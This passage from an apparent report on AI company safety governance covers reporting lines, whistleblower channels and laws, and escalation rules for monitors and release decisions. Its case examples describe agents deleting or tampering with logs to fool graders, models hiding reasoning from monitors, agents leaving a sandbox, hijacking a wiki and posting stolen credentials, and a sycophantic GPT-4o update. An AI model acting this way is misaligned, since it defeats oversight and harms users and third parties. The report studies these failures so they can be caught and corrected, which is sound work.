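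Most of Boeing's other engineers had reported mostly to the leaders of the aircraft programmes, who were responsible for cost and delivery. In September 2019 the company made its engineers report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, and set up a safety organization under him. Programme leaders still needed the engineers' work every day, so this too was dual reporting, but the engineers' main reporting line was now outside the programme. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in choosing the representatives and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with their work.

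An expert panel required by Congress reviewed the results in February 2024, five years after the crashes. It found that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere with representatives or retaliate against them. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, so somebody with an interest in the schedule could still affect a representative's income.

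In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory hadn't put its bolts back. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence of whether design engineers had become more willing to object. For Boeing, as for OpenAI, no published figures compare how many concerns reached decision makers before and after the change.

### Matching the arrangement to the problem

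The entries below are based on these cases and on judgement. None of the evidence comes from a direct comparison of the three arrangements in an AI company.

| Arrangement | Access | Leverage | Expertise | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | Early and informal | Weak if the team's leader objects | Deep knowledge of one model, but perhaps a narrow view | The researcher comes to share the team's view of what is normal, or keeps quiet to protect her career |
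| Independent function | Late, unless it has a right to data and meetings | Strong if its head has high standing and can reach the board | Can compare models, but may miss details | The team explains problems away, or the function files warnings that nobody acts on |
| Dual reporting | Early, through daily work | Fairly strong if the outside manager really controls pay | Deep, with specialist support from outside | The team leader regains control of her appraisal, or each manager assumes the other is dealing with the concern |

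A company can choose different arrangements for different safety staff. Those who design safeguards or adjust training need to be in the model team, because most of their work is changing the model. Those who write the assessment for the release decision have a greater need for an independent manager. An engineer who builds the log monitoring and then reports on whether it works is assessing her own work, even if she is scrupulous about it.

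Evaluators fall in between, and dual reporting probably suits them best. The evaluator who found the deleted logs needs to know how the agent was trained, but she has to be able to write a finding that her team won't like. Her manager outside the team should read some of her transcripts each month and write her appraisal before asking the team leader for comments. The team leader should not be able to reassign her in the weeks before a launch.

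An independent function's budget deserves as much attention as its reporting line. The company can reserve a fixed amount of computing power for safety tests and require the board's approval to reduce it. Superalignment's reported share of computing power shows why a promise isn't enough. The function also needs access to the model, training records and release plans without having to ask the model team each time. Otherwise it will end up accepting explanations it can't check, as Société Générale's control staff did.

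Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. American nuclear regulations require quality assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule, to raise problems, but they let each company choose its exact organization chart. An AI company could apply the same test by asking who could penalize each evaluator for delaying a launch.

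A company that changes its reporting lines could learn more from the change than outside observers have been able to learn from OpenAI's. It could first move the evaluators of half its model teams, chosen at random, to an outside manager, and move the rest six months later. In the meantime, it could compare how early each group raised problems and how often the teams made changes in response. With only a few teams, the results would be imprecise, and people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a change. But the comparison would avoid much of the selection problem in the bank studies, because the most careful teams couldn't choose the stronger arrangement for themselves.

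## Giving staff a route around their managers

An evaluator may need the chief executive to hear about the deleted logs even when her team leader influences her pay. She can use a bypass channel, a route to decision makers that does not pass through her own managers. A company can set one up faster than it can reorganize, and the channel only has to carry concerns that don't get through the ordinary reporting line.

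In the earlier example of four managers who each pass on 80% of what they hear, a concern had a 41% chance of reaching the decision maker. Suppose the company adds a second route that works half the time, whether or not the first one does. It would deliver half of the 59% of concerns that the reporting line loses, raising the total that arrive to about 70%.

Most of that gain disappears if both routes end with one executive who does most of the filtering. Suppose he dismisses half of all concerns, and would dismiss the same ones whichever route they took. If 82% of concerns reach him through the reporting line and all of them reach him through the bypass, the routes still deliver 41% and 50% on their own, but only 50% together. The bypass then adds 9 percentage points instead of nearly 30. The loss is smaller if the executive filters less. If he were the last of the four managers and passed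 on 80% of the concerns that reached him, the two routes together would deliver about 65%.

These figures also hold only if the evaluator always tries both routes. But she may think her manager is dealing with the problem, because nobody has told her it stopped two levels up. If only a fifth of the people whose concerns have stalled try the bypass, the share of concerns that get through rises from 41% to just 47%.

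### Five kinds of channel

The table describes how each channel usually works. The failures are partly judgement, since nobody has compared the five in AI companies.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Who investigates | What the reporter hears | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door to executives | The executive she writes to | Whoever the executive asks, often her own department | A personal reply, or nothing | The executive sends the question back down, or simply says no |
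| Designated safety officer | One senior person | The officer, with technical staff | Whatever the officer chooses to tell her | The officer helped make the decision she is questioning |
| Anonymous hotline | Compliance or legal staff | The same staff, with advice from experts | Messages through the hotline | The staff can't judge the evidence, or the details reveal who she is |
| Line to the board | A director or a board committee | The committee, or outsiders it hires | Often very little | The committee next meets after the launch |
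| Regulator | An attorney general or agency | The agency, if it has the power and the expertise | Possibly nothing for months | The danger breaks no law |

Letting staff contact leaders directly is the easiest of these routes to set up. In 2024 OpenAI said it held regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Staff can also email an executive without scheduling a meeting, as they would have to for a skip-level. But the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring got a reply about the release schedule, and their emails led to no change.

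An employee at Google DeepMind also had a direct route to executives. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is the employee's account of raising objections to the company's work for the US Department of Homeland Security. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested emailing three executives directly, and the employee did. Transformer, a publication about AI, carried a further account of the employee's attempt to stop a deal with the Pentagon, which ended in the employee's resignation. The dispute was about customers rather than a model's behaviour. A direct route helps staff voice a concern and helps the concern climb to an executive, but it gives staff no extra power when the executive weighs it.

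### What three companies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left it unclear where an evaluator should go if everyone has followed the rules but she still thinks a model is unsafe. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and that Compliance manages, though OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion. The policy covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include weak safeguards and gaps in launch processes.

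Compliance then consults experts to find out "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision with enough information. This is a sensible test for a bypass channel, because it checks whether the concern reached the decision makers and leaves the decision with them. A concern they have overruled will normally go no further. Compliance can close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, the process is not a formal investigation.

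The experts Compliance consults may be the same people staff were trying to bypass. For example, Compliance might ask the head of evaluation about the deleted logs when he was the one who wrote "probably tidying". OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but its policy mentions no such check for safety concerns. It also promises people who report misconduct an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. People who report a safety concern are told only that the review has ended.

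Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that the anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, an outside vendor. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

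This route gets a report in one step to one of the two people who decide on risk. But he may have approved the assessment the evaluator is disputing. Sending a copy to a director would take almost no effort and would protect her if he dismissed the report. The published policy also covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so if Anthropic had never promised to keep the agent's logs, it isn't clear that she could use it.

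Google DeepMind publicly relies on the rules of its parent company, Alphabet, whose *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation and offers a helpline for people who want to remain anonymous. Google DeepMind gave more detail in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey in which AI companies described their own rules. It said that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 days and gives an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to its leaders or to a regulator. OpenAI said that it had no specific timelines.

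| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline. OpenAI says it cannot get at data that would identify the caller | Anonymous channel with technical protection, and confidentiality for people who give their names | Anonymous helpline with technical protection |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. "Honest feedback or performance management" doesn't count | Forbidden, with set penalties and a procedure for investigating claims | Forbidden, with set penalties and a procedure for investigating claims |

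Much of the table relies on what the companies told the institute, and staff may not find the same promises in a document they can read. A companion page, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), scored single items up to 10 and gave the three companies nearly equal averages of 4.7 for Anthropic, 4.8 for OpenAI and 4.9 for Google. But OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic got 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches, and OpenAI has revised its own.

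OpenAI's exception for performance management matters because a bad appraisal can be retaliation or a team leader's honest opinion, and the two are hard to tell apart. An employee may also be unable to enforce the promise. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly, and American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that reporting internally doesn't protect employees from retaliation, but not that it is riskier than reporting externally, since most people probably try internal reporting first.

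### What the law requires

California has the most developed rules in force. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously. It must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report.

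Under the quarterly rule, no manager can stop a qualifying report from reaching the board. But the process is slow, and a report made a week before a launch could reach the directors almost three months after the launch.

If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The company also cannot use a contract to stop her from reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

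SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes an evaluator. To qualify, she must also believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the case of the deleted logs, nobody could reasonably conclude from three odd runs in 200 that such a danger exists.

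She might do better with the other ground. If the company states in its published safety framework that it monitors the agent by reading its logs, and she knows that the logs sometimes disappear, the company may be making a materially false statement or failing to follow its framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that any employee may report such a violation under California's older whistleblower law.

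The same analysis lists several weaknesses in SB 53. The law doesn't cover contractors, who do much of the industry's testing. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, though a court can also award damages. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation, so someone could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a state task force had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but the legislature narrowed the protections in the final weeks of bargaining with the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and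 other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

Other states have copied California's template. Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and companies there must have anonymous channels by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar law that Illinois' governor signed on 6 July 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law also requires monthly updates.

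Lawyers disagree about whether New York's AI law protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states' AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three more closely, found no such provisions in New York's. An evaluator in New York can still rely on the state's general labour law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. That law may be more useful than SB 53 in the case of the deleted logs.

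There is no equivalent federal law for AI safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Crowell & Moring judged in mid-2026 that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term. Securities law does protect employees of public companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report that the company has misled investors.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive obliges employers with 50 or more staff to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Staff may also go straight to the authorities. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and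 having staff who actively use the internal channels. None of this covers an evaluator in London, where British law applies.

A regulator may also have no power over the problem an employee reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had died and the damage was not catastrophic. If an employee had phoned the attorney general in May about agents reaching the internet, the state would have had no clear authority to stop them.

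### Why more reports can be a good sign

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. A company that gets 40 reports in its hotline's first year therefore does not necessarily have a problem. In a 2018 article based on an earlier version of the work and reposted by NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers estimated that when a company's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

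The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. In a hypothetical example, one company has 100 problems and its staff report a tenth of them, while another has 40 and its staff report half. The second company gets twice as many reports (20 against 10) but has fewer unreported problems (20 against 90).

The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reporting and treat people decently, and NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems. The reports were also about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can usually establish what happened, but it may be impossible to establish whether a model was hiding something. An AI company can still conclude with some confidence that it shouldn't aim for zero reports. Stubben and Welch met executives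 who had that aim, and pointed out that a company can easily achieve it by not telling employees about the system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, so a lack of hotline reports at an AI company may be very weak evidence that employees have no concerns.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature an annual summary, without names, of the employee reports that reach the state. The summary won't include reports that stay inside companies.

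### Reporting to somebody who can't punish you

Aviation has the best-known example of a reporting channel that people use in large numbers. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

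The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone to ask questions. They then remove everything that could identify the person and return the strip as proof that they reported. If the same event leads to an enforcement case, somebody who reported within ten days generally escapes the penalty, provided the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident.

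People have sent more than two million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA warns the authorities about urgent hazards. Its analysts fully process only a fraction of the reports, which NASA publishes in a searchable database. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't tell how common any problem is, and it would be difficult to show how many accidents the system has prevented. But the number of reports does show that professionals will describe their own errors once they trust the recipient.

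The system differs from a company hotline in ways that an AI company could copy. The recipient has no stake in the schedule and can't affect anyone's career. The analysts know aviation, so they can recognize what matters in a vague report. They keep the reporter's name only until they have asked their questions. This suits a concern like the evaluator's better than full anonymity, because on a team of six, a note about deleted logs in a coding agent identifies its author anyway. She needs someone technically competent who knows her name and keeps it from her managers.

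Within one company, a researcher who reports to a board committee could do this job. The committee would pay her, and she would have access to the models and could phone the decision maker during launch week. The 70% figure depends on her failing for different reasons than the managers do. The aviation system is a weaker guide to speed, because it is good at finding patterns across many flights but would not be used to stop a plane from departing.

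### When staff go outside

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". According to TechRepublic's summary, they wanted companies to end agreements that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise risks with the company, regulators or independent organizations, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

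The hotline was two months old by then and evidently hadn't satisfied the signatories. Staff had other reasons for distrust. Until that May, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. Some employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive, and Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman about it. OpenAI dropped the requirement, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. The public pressure probably helped, although outsiders can't know what the company would have done without it.

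People who resign, as several OpenAI safety staff did that year, can speak more freely afterwards, but they lose access to the models and leave their colleagues with one fewer ally. Those who stay and talk to a reporter risk losing their jobs. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even if the danger is imminent. European law protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time.

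Some staff take the risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

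An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Both replies concern company decisions, and neither they nor the article address whether the employees had raised these fears internally or what answer they got. If they had, the companies had overruled them, and another hotline would not have helped. If they hadn't, staff at two companies with anonymous channels and published promises thought a journalist was the better option.

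Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's release pause six days later, but he had been arguing for a slower pace since at least September, so the article may have played no part. The press is a flawed way to reach a decision maker because newspapers protect their sources by removing the details needed to check a claim, such as the model, the test and the date. An executive might read that staff are worried about deception, for example, without learning that an agent deleted its log in three runs.

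## Setting rules for escalation and for the release meeting

A concern can reach the people who decide on a release, on time and in its author's own words, without changing their decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It began rolling back the update four days later.

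### The GPT-4o update

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

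Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some felt that something was off.

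Nobody doing these checks explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, but the launch process had no specific test for either.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It hasn't named the people who decided. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

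This was an overruled concern, because the people deciding knew about the testers' unease, considered it and went ahead. How well they understood it is less clear, since the testers couldn't name the problem. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. OpenAI may also have failed earlier to connect the testers with people studying emotional reliance. If the two groups had talked, the testers might have replaced "slightly off" with "it agrees with whatever I tell it", which is much harder to dismiss.

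Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and add tests for sycophancy. For some updates, it planned an extra trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

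### Did commercial pressure decide?

The rival explanation is that leaders usually hear about safety concerns but go ahead for commercial reasons. In the GPT-4o case, leaders did hear the concerns. OpenAI's review doesn't mention a competitor or a deadline, but the results the company trusted came from users' ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which also show how popular a product is likely to be. A company can therefore favour commercial success even if nobody at the meeting mentions money.

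According to staff accounts from 2026, executives cited the release schedule when two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring of tests, and some of the staff Mills interviewed feared that profit would come first.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, so he saw more release decisions than most staff. When he resigned, he called for nuclear-style safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by "trial and error", finding problems after release and then improving its guardrails. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) says he was criticising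 a culture focused on rapid development. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson was criticizing a policy that leaders had chosen knowingly, so better communication wouldn't address his criticism. The policy worked tolerably well for GPT-4o because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. It would work much worse for a coding agent that had misused customers' passwords over a weekend, since withdrawing the agent wouldn't undo the damage.

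The best evidence on the other side comes from September 2026, when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had voiced, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done. OpenAI had been expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the next month.

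In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. By late 2026 it was willing to delay an important product because of how a model behaved, as it had promised after GPT-4o. But Jain's staff had test scores, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would now act on an impression alone.

OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by delaying. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that a few days earlier the company had paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Its president was due at a White House event on AI the day after it announced the delay. Launching a model that was worse at staying within its authorized scope would have been commercially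 dangerous that week. The case shows that leaders don't always launch, but they may still have delayed because of their incentives.

| Decision | Did the people deciding know of the concern? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, as a vague unease | Launched, because users liked it |
| Monitoring of tests, months before July 2026 | Yes, by email | Kept to the schedule, by the employees' account |
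| Restart of cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | Not of the message board | Restarted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, with test scores | Delayed the release |

A success rate calculated from four cases like these would be unreliable. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision because the model had failed in public, and it had good reason to publicize the Astra delay. If leaders overrule a concern and nothing goes wrong, outsiders will probably never hear about it. Still, decision makers knew of the concern in three of the four cases, so a company also needs rules for what happens after a concern reaches them.

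### Writing an escalation rule

An escalation rule specifies in writing which observations staff must pass on, to whom and how fast. It should also cover who can stop the activity, who can restart it, and what happens if nobody answers. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warning signs had contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and promised clearer rules on most of these points.

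The trigger for escalation should be something staff can observe, regardless of how they interpret it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board but judged that the test could continue. A rule such as "Page the research lead when agents in separate runs exchange messages" would have made that judgement unnecessary. OpenAI is drafting triggers like this for attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of other companies' security controls.

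The evaluator's three runs might not meet any of these triggers, because deleting a log isn't clearly an attempt to get around a boundary. But OpenAI found that the models it investigated had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool automated graders, although the attempts it saw didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors read. A trigger for deleting or tampering with logs should cover any record of the agent's own actions, because the evaluator doesn't know which records a safeguard relies on and couldn't apply a trigger limited to those.

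Small differences in a rule's wording can affect whether people think it applies. In February 2026, safety experts and OpenAI disagreed over a sentence in the company's own safety framework. The experts argued that it required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the High level for cyber risk, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated (Fortune, 2026).

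The people writing the rule can find such gaps by giving a draft and ten past cases to people who weren't involved in either, and asking which cases would trigger the rule. They should also decide what happens when nobody has measured one of the rule's conditions. For example, the company could require the extra safeguards until tests have shown that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

A page should go to people from more than one team. OpenAI's monitors now alert researchers as well as security engineers, which makes it less likely that specialists in one field will misjudge an alert on their own. OpenAI also promises to handle misbehaviour that employees notice, but its published time limits start with an automated alert. It was employees who noticed the message board in May. Anyone who sees behaviour on the list should be able to send the same page that the monitor sends.

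Someone also has to be responsible for telling outsiders about incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI's planned protocol covers decisions about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

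### Thirty minutes

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If responders can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If every step takes as long as these limits allow, the activity could continue for an hour. That would be a quick response for a company, but agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose its internal configuration at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board. Those 26 minutes are less than OpenAI's target allows for the first notification. Companies may therefore need to stop agents automatically once they have crossed a serious boundary, and have people investigate afterwards. OpenAI calls fully autonomous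 shutdown for severe problems its "end goal".

Whoever is on call should have the authority to stop a run. OpenAI lets paged responders end experiments, but they also need the means to do so. After the alert on 19 July, staff soon stopped the active runs of the test. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but they then found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools that halt every run of a given type, and these may matter as much as the wording of the rule.

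Restarting should be harder, because the people who want to restart have had time to find out what happened. The person approving it should have to read every alert from the same test over the past month. Under that rule, whoever restarted the cybersecurity tests in July would have seen the June finding about the message board. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Staff need a more exact condition than this public one, including who has to be confident and what evidence they need.

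If nobody answers a severe alert about a test or training run, the run should stop. OpenAI said in August that it was working on software to do this. An unnecessary stop costs money, but if a pause costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is greater than C/H. For example, if a night's pause costs $200,000 and an incident costs $50 million (both invented figures), the threshold is 0.4%. With a threshold that low, on-call staff who wait until a problem seems probable will pause far too seldom.

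A launch needs a different default for unanswered concerns. Each one could go on the agenda of the release meeting as unresolved, and the decision maker would have to decide on it explicitly. If a missing reply automatically blocked the release, one busy reviewer could delay it indefinitely, and managers would soon find ways around the rule.

| Part of the rule | Test or training run | Concern about a planned release |
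|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent crosses a boundary, contacts agents in other runs or alters a record of its actions | Staff see any of these, or a tester thinks the model's behaviour is wrong and can give an example |
| Who must hear | On-call security engineer and on-call researcher | The concern's owner and every team whose work it affects |
| Time limit | 30 minutes to show that the alert is false | One working day to reply, and an answer before the release meeting |
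| Who can stop | Either person on call | The decision maker |
| Who can restart or approve | A named leader who has read the earlier alerts | The decision maker, in writing |
| If nobody answers | The run stops automatically | The concern goes to the meeting as unresolved |

The left-hand column partly follows OpenAI's rules, while the right-hand column is a suggestion. Much of OpenAI's version was still a plan in August. The monitors, pages and 30-minute expectation were in place, but the company was still working out its severity levels and who could approve a restart.

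### How many false alarms to accept

A rule with broad triggers will lead staff to raise many concerns that turn out to be harmless. Suppose staff raise 400 concerns a quarter and 4 are serious. Someone screens them and passes on 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the rest. On average, the decision maker then receives 3.6 serious concerns and 19.8 harmless ones, or about 23 in total. More than five in six of these are false alarms, even though the screen is rather good, because harmless concerns were far more common to begin with.

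The person screening could be stricter or looser.

| Screen | Passes on | Sent up each quarter | Serious ones among them | Serious ones missed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% of serious concerns, 1% of others | 6 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Middle | 90% of serious concerns, 5% of others | 23 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Loose | 98% of serious concerns, 20% of others | 83 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

The strict screen looks best to the people at the top because more than a third of the concerns they receive are serious, but they won't see the six serious concerns a year that it stops. With the loose screen, they would miss almost nothing at first. But if each concern took ten minutes of a 12-person meeting, they would spend 166 working hours a quarter on concerns, compared with 47 with the middle screen. After a few weeks in which 19 out of 20 concerns turned out not to be serious, they would probably stop reading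 carefully.

Two screens in a row can do better than either alone. A technical reviewer could spend half a day on each of the 83 concerns from the loose screen, which would take one person about eight weeks each quarter. If the reviewer passed on 95% of the serious concerns and 15% of the rest, the decision maker would get about 16 concerns, 3.7 of them serious. Compared with the middle screen, this would slightly increase the number of serious concerns that get through and cut false alarms by about 40%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to dismiss a serious concern that the first screen nearly missed than any other serious concern, but in practice both could misjudge an unfamiliar problem.

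Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that automated monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, though this varies a great deal. A company can reduce the extra computing by monitoring fewer runs, as OpenAI did before July, but it won't know what problems it missed in the others.

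Most people whose concerns reach the decision maker will have been wrong, about 20 of the 23 with the middle screen. A manager who treats a false alarm as poor judgement will therefore penalize mostly people who followed the rule. If staff responded by raising half as many concerns of every kind, they would raise only two serious ones each quarter, and even a perfect screen couldn't recover the serious concerns that staff kept to themselves.

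Nobody knows in advance which concerns are serious, so a company can't calculate these percentages from its records. It can still set how strict the screen is according to the consequences of a wrong decision. A loose screen suits a decision to pause a test overnight, and a stricter one suits a decision to hold back a finished product, provided the company can withdraw the product before it does much harm.

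### Running the release meeting

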